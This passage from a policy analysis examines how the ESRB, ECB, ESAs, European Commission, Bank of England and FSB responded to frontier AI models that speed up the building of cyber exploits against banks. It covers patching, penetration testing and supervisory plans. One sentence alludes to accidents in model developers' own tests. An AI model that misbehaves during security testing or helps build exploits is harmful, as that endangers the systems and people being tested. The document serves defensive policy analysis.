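Supervisors should also make sure that firms' boards are "fully committed" to reducing the risk. Each firm should have clear lines of responsibility, plan its responses and invest accordingly. Directors matter because many hard choices about patching are business decisions. If an exploit for the online banking module in the earlier example appears on a Friday evening, the bank must either install an untested patch or switch off online payments for the weekend. A technician can rarely make that decision alone,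 and the bank loses hours if it first has to find out who can.

### Banks and payment operators

The ESRB asks "public and private operators" to thoroughly review and update their cybersecurity. This request directly follows a sentence about payment and settlement systems, so it may apply only to the organisations that run them. Most of the ESRB's requests reach ordinary banks indirectly, through their supervisors. But the ESRB also says in its reasons for the Warning that all critical infrastructure, especially financial institutions, must prepare in good time for attacks that use frontier AI models.

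For a bank with the faulty online banking module, a serious review would start with the assumption that it has weeks to install a patch. The bank would need a way to disconnect the module from its other systems within hours, and staff it could move to patching during a surge. The Warning doesn't go into this detail, so each bank has to work out with its supervisor what counts as thorough.

### The EU and its member states

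In the Warning, the ESRB asks for timely measures to give the EU and its member states access to new models. It wants these measures to suit banking, insurance and securities markets, and it wants the ESAs to contribute their knowledge of each. It doesn't say who should negotiate with the developers.

In the press release, the ESRB goes further and calls on the EU to build up its own capacity, expertise and strategic autonomy. Achieving autonomy is much slower and more expensive than gaining access, but the ESRB doesn't suggest a budget or a date.

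The ESRB also wants a coordinated response from AI companies, software makers, security firms, open-source maintainers, financial institutions and authorities, but puts nobody in charge of organising it. In the Warning, it says the crisis coordination framework that grew out of its 2021 recommendation is valuable and already operational. But that framework connects only financial authorities, so the AI companies and software makers would need another forum.

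The ESRB's General Board will reassess the danger at every quarterly meeting and consider further action if necessary. It will also consider whether to change its risk assessments and future scenarios.

### Four weak areas

The ESRB says in the Warning that frontier AI models weaken firms' resilience, particularly in four areas. It doesn't group its requests by area, but most of them fit into one.

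| Weak area | The problem | Closest request | What the ESRB leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | Attackers may have an exploit before firms can safely install the patch | Plan timely responses | How fast to patch, and how much testing firms may skip |
| Defenders' capability | Firms must test their systems, and detect and stop attacks, against AI-equipped attackers | Access to models, investment and cooperation | Who gets help first, and who pays |
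| Concentration | Firms rely on a few AI and cloud providers and on the same software | EU capacity and strategic autonomy | Whether each firm needs a substitute supplier |
| Authorities' capability | Supervisors' expectations, stress tests and crisis plans may fall behind the models | Take the risk into account in supervision and testing | How many specialists supervisors need |

Time is the most urgent of the four, but the ESRB's request about it is among the vaguest. The ESRB acknowledges in a footnote that rules on testing and managing changes can slow a firm's defences, but it does not ask authorities to say when a firm may shorten those steps.

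DORA's detailed rules allow emergency changes, so a bank can patch faster when attackers already have an exploit. But if the rushed patch causes a payments outage, the bank can't be sure how its supervisor will judge the decision. It would take supervisors little effort to jointly state how much testing they expect in an emergency, and doing so would make banks somewhat less hesitant to patch quickly.

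In discussing concentration, the ESRB counts shared open-source components among the dependencies, but it asks nobody to pay for their upkeep. Maintainers already had a long backlog of flaws to patch. Paying for more maintainers would help every bank that uses the software, probably much sooner than a European AI model would.

### The tests named in the Warning

The ESRB wants authorities to consider cooperation between firms and within each sector alongside existing tests, and a footnote to the Warning lists four kinds of test. In threat-led penetration testing, hired specialists study the attackers a firm is most likely to face, then use those attackers' methods to try to break into its live systems. Threat intelligence-based ethical red teaming (TIBER) is the European central banks' framework for such tests, and advanced red teaming is a more flexible version. A cyber resilience stress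 test assumes that an attack has succeeded and examines how well the firm keeps essential services running and recovers.

Penetration testers examining the online banking module might discover that one customer can open another's account. In a stress test, the supervisor would tell the bank that thieves had been using this flaw for a week, then ask how it would stop the theft, correct the balances and keep wage payments going through. A bank could do well in either test and badly in the other.

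DORA requires only selected firms to run penetration tests, normally at least once every three years. If the length of task that AI models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, the rate the UK's AISI estimated in February, it would grow about 200-fold in the three years between tests. The trend may not last that long, but a bank's 2024 result is a poor guide to how it would cope with the models of late 2026.

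The ESRB lists testing with the help of frontier AI models among the abilities defenders need. This could make tests cheap enough to run every few months, even at small banks, but it would need close human supervision to prevent accidents like those in the model developers' own tests.

These tests usually examine one firm at a time, another weakness that cooperation could offset. DORA lets firms that share a supplier test it together, and the results would also be useful to smaller banks that aren't required to run such tests.

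### The legal force of a warning

Under its founding regulation, the ESRB can issue warnings and recommendations. Neither is legally binding, but recommendations put more pressure on the authorities that receive them.

| | Warning | Recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Draws attention to a significant risk | Proposes action against the risk |
| Votes needed to adopt it, if all 37 members vote | 19 | 25 |
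| Votes needed to publish it | 25 | 25 |
| Timeline for a response | Not required | Required |
| Duty to reply | None | The recipient must report what it has done or justify doing nothing |

The duty to reply to a recommendation is often called "act or explain". An authority sends its reply to the European Parliament, the Council of the EU, the Commission and the ESRB. If the ESRB finds the reply inadequate, it informs the authority, the Parliament, the Council and the ESAs. If the recommendation was public, the Parliament can invite the ESRB's chair to present that finding. The ESRB cannot impose fines, so the pressure on an authority comes from having to defend inaction before other institutions.

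Warnings and recommendations both go to public bodies, such as member states, national supervisors, the ESAs or the ECB as a banking supervisor. The ESRB can also send the Commission recommendations about EU legislation. The regulation does not list banks, software makers or AI companies as recipients. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore have no duty to answer the Warning, even though the ESRB says it needs help from AI companies, among others.

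A warning still has some legal effect. The ESRB must monitor what authorities do about it, and the ESAs' founding rules require them to ensure that ESRB warnings and recommendations are properly followed up. Under a separate emergency procedure, the ESRB can send a confidential warning to the Council, where the member states' ministers meet. The Council can then declare an emergency, which gives the ESAs additional powers.

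The ESRB describes its Warning as "of a general nature". The regulation distinguishes general warnings from specific ones but defines neither. The ESRB did not single out any country or authority as having a particular problem, and it addressed most of its requests to "authorities" or "relevant authorities". This general approach suits a danger that affects every member state, but it also makes the Warning easier to ignore, because a national supervisor with few cyber specialists can assume that the ESRB mainly meant someone else.

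The ESRB was more specific in its earlier work on housing. In 2016, it sent separate warnings to eight countries about risks in their housing markets. Three years later, it sent recommendations to six of them, which then had to act or explain why they had not. A warning can therefore lead to stronger measures, but three years would be far too long to wait when AI models improve every few months.

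### Whether a warning was enough

The Warning sets no deadline of its own, defines no measure of success and does not demand more capital. The only deadline for banks it mentions comes from the ECB, which gave large euro area banks until 31 October to produce action plans.

Speed is a good argument for the ESRB's choice of a warning over a recommendation. The Board adopted the Warning less than twelve weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A recommendation would have required agreement on what each authority should do and by when, at a time when the ESRB believed that no fully effective remedy existed. Central bankers from 27 countries can agree that a danger exists more easily than they can agree on a remedy, even though publishing the Warning took the same two-thirds majority as adopting a recommendation.

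Under DORA, banks already have a legal duty to manage technology risk, and supervisors can enforce it, so the ESRB could reasonably try to change priorities without proposing new obligations. Many of the people who would have to carry out the requests also sit on the Board. The lack of a capital requirement is also easy to defend, because capital does little to get a bank's systems working again.

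However, a legal duty does not guarantee good defences. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reported that the ECB's latest annual review had found deficiencies at 92% of lenders, and that nearly three-quarters had received poor supervisory scores. Some of the deficiencies may be minor. Still, almost two years after DORA began to apply, the problem appears to be compliance more than a lack of rules. That supports the ESRB's decision to work through supervisors, but it also suggests that the ESRB should have asked them for something more specific than giving the subject "appropriate priority".

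The vague wording will also make it hard to judge whether the Warning worked. A board of directors that discusses AI once a year could call itself fully committed. A supervisor could instead ask each bank how many days it takes to install critical patches, but that figure alone would reward banks for skipping tests, so the supervisor would also have to count the outages that patches cause. The ESRB could have asked authorities to collect both figures without waiting for a proven remedy.

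A warning was probably the right choice in June, when the Board had only a few months of evidence. The case for issuing only a warning weakened over the following months, as an open-weight model that could build working exploits appeared and the number of patches rose sharply. On 3 December, Clancy (2026, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*) reported calls for authorities to find "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by big technology companies.

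The ESRB could address both in a short recommendation. It could ask supervisors to state by a fixed date how much testing a bank may skip in an emergency, and ask the Commission whether software makers' duties under the Cyber Resilience Act could apply in full before December 2027. The authorities could still refuse, but they would have to explain why.

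## The ECB's letter to banks and the other supervisors' follow-up

On the day the ESRB published its Warning, Claudia Buch, chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, asked the chief executive of every significant institution for a plan against AI-assisted attacks by 31 October (Buch, 2026, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*). The Warning itself set no deadline. Buch's request came from the supervisors who inspect these banks and score them every year.

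### What the ECB asked for

Buch describes the change as a long-term shift in the threat and makes each bank's board responsible for the response. The bank must first assess how the shift affects it. Its plan should then set out concrete measures, the resources for them, who is responsible and when each measure will be finished.

In the short term, Buch wants banks to patch faster and in larger volumes, improve their monitoring and detection, and check that they manage their technology suppliers well enough for the new conditions. She wants them to start with systems connected to the internet, since an attacker can reach these without already being inside the bank's network. In the longer term, she wants banks to replace old technology, strengthen defences inside the network and get better at recovering from attacks. She also announced a separate letter on quantum computers, which may one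 day break today's encryption. Banks will need many of the same specialists to prepare for that.

The letter (SSM-2026-0301) is a request rather than a formal legal decision. But banks have good reason to comply, because the ECB relies on their existing duties under DORA, as the law firm Linklaters (2026) points out. Each bank sends its plan to its Joint Supervisory Team, the group of ECB and national supervisors assigned to it. The team will discuss the plan and monitor progress, and it also helps set the bank's annual score.

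Buch also tells banks to fix without delay the relevant weaknesses that supervisors have already found. This may be the most useful demand in the letter, because checking whether an old finding is still open doesn't require predicting what AI models will do next year.

In return, the ECB postponed its annual IT Risk Questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027. It may also adjust inspections case by case and give banks more time to fix weaknesses in less urgent areas. This is a sensible trade, since the same people often answer the questionnaire and organise the patching. However, the ECB must wait five more months for its regular data on banks' technology while the threat is changing quickly.

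The ECB will partly make up for this by comparing all the plans, looking for common problems and sharing its conclusions with the banks. However, Buch did not ask for common figures, such as how many days a bank takes to install a critical patch. Plans without such figures will be harder to compare than questionnaires.

### What a plan has to contain

An annex to the letter lists six areas that every plan should cover. The actions under each area are only "for consideration", so a bank has to address the area but can choose its own measures. The last column of the table gives a hypothetical example of what a bank with the faulty online banking module from the earlier example might write.

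| Area | Actions the ECB suggests | Possible entry in the plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exposed systems | List all systems and their outside components, and reduce what attackers can reach | List every component of the module and close two unused login pages by December |
| Patching | Prepare staff, procedures and supplier contracts for more frequent patches | Install critical patches for the module within three days, starting in March |
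| Monitoring | Watch access records and network traffic more closely | Raise an alarm when one login opens more than five customers' accounts |
| Governance, money, training and suppliers | Check whether budgets and staff are sufficient, and ask how ready suppliers are | Hire six testers and name a director who can switch off online payments at any hour |
| Defences inside the network | Assume that attackers will get in, divide the network and replace old systems | Separate the module from the payment system by the end of 2027 |
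| Response and recovery | Practise for fast attacks, destroyed data and supplier failures | Restore account balances from a protected copy in a test every six months |

A bank could fill in all six rows and still have a weak plan. "We will accelerate patching" is too vague for a supervisor to check, unlike a promise to cut installation time from 21 days to three by the end of March, with six more testers and a named manager in charge. But the ECB sets no minimum, so another bank could promise ten days and still formally meet the request. Even three days may be too slow, because the open-weight model GLM-5.3 never took more than two to build an attack on Firefox. The plan should therefore also explain how the bank would isolate a system it cannot patch in time.

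Buch also wants banks to add limits related to more frequent patching to their risk appetite framework, the document in which a board sets out how much risk it will accept. A board could decide, for example, that the bank must move staff to patching whenever more than 20 critical patches are overdue. Without such a limit, the backlog might grow for weeks before any director heard of it.

The annex ends by suggesting that banks consider whether their rules for granting new loans still reflect the threat. A manufacturer that cannot operate for a month after an attack may miss its loan payments, so a bank with good defences could still lose money because a borrower's are poor.

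### New risks or faster old ones

According to Buch, the new models "do not introduce entirely new risks" but greatly increase the speed and scale of existing ones. On the same day, the ESRB described a structural increase in risk for which no fully effective framework exists. The two positions are closer than they sound. Buch presents her demands as in line with the ESRB's Warning, and Lagarde both heads the ECB and chairs the ESRB.

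The institutions' different jobs explain much of the contrast. A bank supervisor needs existing law to back up its demands, and Buch says DORA's requirements are still "highly relevant and valid". If she had told banks the rules could not work, they might have asked why they should spend more to follow them. The ESRB does not supervise banks, so it can say more freely that something is missing.

Both can also be right about the same attack. Patching late was already dangerous for a bank, but attackers can now exploit flaws so quickly that a bank can follow every rule and still patch too late.

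There is still disagreement about whether good plans at individual banks would be enough. Linklaters identifies three imbalances in the Warning: the EU depends on foreign AI developers, costs are falling for attackers and rising for defenders, and some financial firms have far fewer resources than others. Buch's demands deal mainly with the imbalance between attackers and defenders. She does not ask how a bank would get access to the most capable models, and she wrote only to significant institutions, which generally have the most staff and money.

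National supervisors directly oversee the smaller banks. Germany's supervisor, BaFin, has repeatedly warned about frontier AI models, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*. Even if every large bank carried out an excellent plan, small banks could still be easy targets, and one supplier's failure could stop many firms at once. Those remaining risks justify the ESRB's stronger language, though neither institution has estimated how large they are.

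### The European Supervisory Authorities' two statements

On 7 July, the ESAs (2026) endorsed the Warning, urged financial firms to adapt their defences, and promised to work with national supervisors on clearer expectations. The ESAs' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026) followed on 31 July and is addressed to financial entities generally, including the smaller firms that did not get Buch's letter.

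The second statement groups the work under prevention, detection and management. Firms should know what systems they have, look for intruders continuously and prepare for several systems failing together. An annex gives examples of suitable measures, but the ESAs say it adds no requirements and is not a complete checklist.

The ESAs' advice on patching is more detailed than Buch's. They suggest that firms look into automatic patching for high-risk systems and later extend it to backup systems. A bank that patches only its main payment system could switch to the backup during an attack and find the same flaw there. The ESAs also want clear criteria for which patches to automate, enough testing, and a way to undo a bad patch, but they do not say how much testing is enough in an emergency.

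Another suggestion is to keep source code confidential, because an AI model can search leaked code for flaws. This can protect programs a bank has written itself, but not the open-source components inside them. It also conflicts somewhat with using AI for defence, because a bank that scans its programs with a model on an American company's machines has to send its code there and trust that company's security.

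The ESAs expect each firm to take measures that suit its size, complexity and links to other firms. This is fair, since a ten-person insurance broker cannot monitor its network the way a large bank can. But attackers won't use a weaker AI model on a firm just because it is small. Considering links to other firms helps, because a small company that processes payments for many banks should then do more than its size suggests.

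The ESAs also began asking critical technology suppliers how they were dealing with the new models. They used the answers to set priorities for 2027, when they expect their examinations to cover suppliers' readiness. Those examinations of companies such as Microsoft and Google will begin at least eight months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

### The European Commission's action plan

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also dated 7 July, covers the whole economy. It addresses several problems that bank supervisors cannot solve, including access to foreign models and the upkeep of open-source software.

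| Action | Due | Problem it addresses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guidance on protection against AI-powered attacks | From the third quarter of 2026 | Organisations don't know what to do first |
| Better tools and practices for handling vulnerabilities | From the third quarter of 2026 | Existing systems can't cope with so many reports |
| A "blueprint" for access to AI models | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Developers choose users by unclear criteria |
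| A secure platform for testing AI in cyber defence | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Operators can't safely experiment on live systems |
| A pilot campaign for critical open-source software | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Maintainers lack people and tools |
| An EU capacity to evaluate AI models | 2027 | Most independent evaluators are outside the EU |

The access blueprint will give criteria for choosing European users, such as authorities, critical infrastructure operators and security companies. It will be guidance, so it will not create any new obligation for developers to provide access. It would not have stopped the US government's order in June, but the Commission also wants it to set out what the EU should do when a developer or foreign government withdraws access. That part could be valuable if it leads banks to test a substitute model in advance. The Commission will also explore buying access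 jointly with member states.

The Commission plans to match open-source projects with sponsors that can lend skilled people or AI tools. A group of banks could, for example, pay two engineers to help the maintainers of a library they all use. The ESRB did not ask anyone to provide this kind of support. Because the scheme is voluntary, a bank has an incentive to let its competitors pay.

The Commission also plans a competition to develop AI that helps security teams fix vulnerabilities. It says AI has become better at finding flaws than at helping people fix them, which gives attackers an advantage. Many banks would benefit more from a tool that could test a patch against their own systems than from another tool that finds flaws.

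The ESRB's call for strategic autonomy will be much harder to meet. EU programmes under the current budget provide €200 million for research on AI and cybersecurity, but the Commission estimates that Europe would need hundreds of billions of euros to develop its own frontier AI. Most of that would have to come from private investors.

The Commission contradicts the ESRB on the adequacy of existing law more directly than Buch does. It says the EU's cybersecurity and AI laws form a solid framework that can withstand changes in technology if authorities implement them effectively. The Commission proposed those laws, so it has a stake in this judgement. The condition about implementation also matters, because the Cyber Resilience Act does not apply in full until December 2027.

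### The Bank of England's scenarios

In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published the same week, the Bank of England says that the danger depends on how much the models improve, how soon attackers get them and how fast firms adapt. It combines these factors into three scenarios.

| Scenario | Attackers | Defenders | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best case | Gain few new abilities, and slowly | Fix flaws faster than attackers can use them | Constant patching causes outages |
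| Middle case | Gain more, but can't reliably automate attacks on well-defended firms | Large firms adapt, while smaller ones and some suppliers lag | One supplier's failure hits many firms |
| Worst case | Get much better models quickly | Adapt too slowly | Unfixed flaws pile up and allow an attack across the system |

The ESRB's own scenarios differ mainly in who attacks and why. The Bank's approach is more useful for tracking the danger, because people can check over time which conditions have been met. By December the best case already looked optimistic. Since August, anyone had been able to build working exploits with GLM-5.3, and the models had kept improving.

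The Bank also says that AISI's tests had no active defenders, a limit that the ESRB left out. But it argues that even without an attack, a much larger flow of patches could create systemic risk because firms and suppliers would make more mistakes. The American security company Palo Alto Networks, for instance, normally publishes fewer than five vulnerabilities a month, but its May update had 26, most of them found by AI.

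British authorities had started advising firms earlier, with a joint statement in May and industry guidance in June. Five of the 13 pieces of guidance that Buch recommends to banks are British, and two come from EU bodies. The EU was ahead on suppliers, however, having designated 19 as critical in November 2025. Bailey (2026), in *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, told a parliamentary committee on 9 July that he expected the British finance ministry to designate critical suppliers within days.

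The Bank focuses more than the ESRB on recovery from a successful attack. It is considering whether some essential systems need a "bare metal rebuild", in which a firm wipes its machines and reinstalls everything from clean copies. Another option is a stand-in facility that provides a minimum service while the main system is down. Both are expensive, which is a good reason to limit them to services the financial system cannot do without.

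### The Financial Stability Board's letter

Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. On 31 August the FSB (2026) published his letter to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, a group of large economies. He warned about frontier AI's effect on cyber risk and asked governments to support the safe release and use of these models.

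That request goes beyond what Buch or the ESAs can demand, because they supervise financial firms and their suppliers, not the release of AI models. The G20 is a suitable audience because its members include the United States, where the leading developers are based, and China, where most of the strongest open-weight models are made. Bailey also warned that many countries have no system for managing how financial firms use advanced models, according to The Next Web's *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system*.

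CIR Magazine's *Bailey warns G20 over AI cyber risk to markets* reports that Bailey called for financial firms to prepare for failures at several firms or at a shared supplier, and to be able to rebuild their systems from bare metal. The Bank of England raised these concerns in almost the same terms in July. Bailey leads both the Bank and the FSB, so the FSB letter is weak evidence that a second group of experts independently reached the same view.

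The European statements also overlap, because the institutions behind them share several leaders, and the ESRB and the Bank of England both rely on AISI's tests and Anthropic's figures. The institutions' agreement makes coordinated action easier, but it adds less evidence than the same number of independent statements would.

### How ready the banks are

In 2024 the ECB tested how 109 banks would cope if an attack got past their defences and damaged the databases of their core systems. All of them had to describe and document their response, and 28 also had to carry out a real recovery test. The ECB concluded that banks generally had response and recovery plans but needed to improve, for example by meeting their own recovery targets and assessing their dependence on suppliers.

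The 2024 test is useful evidence about recovery, which matters more as attacks become harder to prevent. It did not measure how fast banks patch, and it took place almost two years before Mythos Preview. Buch's letter suggests that by July 2026 some banks had still not fixed the weaknesses the test revealed.

The more recent evidence comes from the ECB's annual supervisory review, in which supervisors assess each bank's risks and controls. Walker reported its findings on cyber and technology risk in November, including the deficiencies at 92% of banks. A bank with one incomplete software list would count the same as a bank that could not restore its accounts, so the figure does not measure how many weaknesses each bank had or how serious they were.

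The poor scores at nearly three-quarters of banks are more worrying, because a score should reflect how serious the problems are. The ECB scores banks from 1 to 4, with 4 the worst, so "poor" presumably means 3 or 4. But a poor score for technology risk in general could result from unreliable data or weak control of suppliers rather than slow patching. The review came out only three weeks after the plans were due, so it is better evidence of where banks started than of what the plans achieved.

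Money is probably not the main obstacle for large banks. The ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), prepared for euro area finance ministers in November, describes banks as financially sound and says they pay out around half of their profits to shareholders, so they could afford more testers. Finding the specialists and replacing decades-old systems will take longer than finding the money.

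### The plans and the calls for faster action

Banks have submitted their plans, and in early December the ECB was reviewing them, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks’ Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* (2026). The plans state only what banks intend to do, so the first evidence of progress will be whether banks meet their own deadlines in 2027.

The ESRB's Board had promised to reassess the danger every quarter. On 4 December, the Greek press reported that the ESRB had raised the alarm again, which suggests that the Board was at least as worried as in July. The reports do not show whether it thought supervisors had done enough.

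The critics Clancy quoted on 3 December wanted quicker answers from authorities, and they have a point. Banks had 116 days to write their plans. A plan finished in July would not have covered the release of GLM-5.3 or Microsoft's unusually large October update.

Supervisors could require each bank to show that it can disconnect any internet-facing system within an hour. This would be safer than ordering banks to install every critical patch within three days, which would push them into skipping tests. The ECB could also share its first lessons before it finishes comparing the banks' plans. For example, if half the banks have supplier contracts that give them no right to emergency patches, the other banks should hear about it within weeks.

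The critics also wanted authorities to act on poor patching by large technology companies. This is a reasonable priority, because a faster patch from Microsoft protects more banks than a better plan at any single bank. But Microsoft released so many fixes in 2026 that it is hard to accuse it of ignoring flaws in its software. Better measures would be how long a supplier takes to release a patch after learning of a serious flaw, and how often its patches fail.

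The ESAs already have some power to pursue this through their oversight of critical suppliers. A supplier that rejects a recommendation must explain why. As a last resort, DORA lets national supervisors order banks to stop using a supplier's service, but the threat is hardly credible against Microsoft because few banks could operate without Windows. The ESAs have a more realistic option, which is to ask all 19 designated suppliers for their patching times without waiting for the 2027 examinations.
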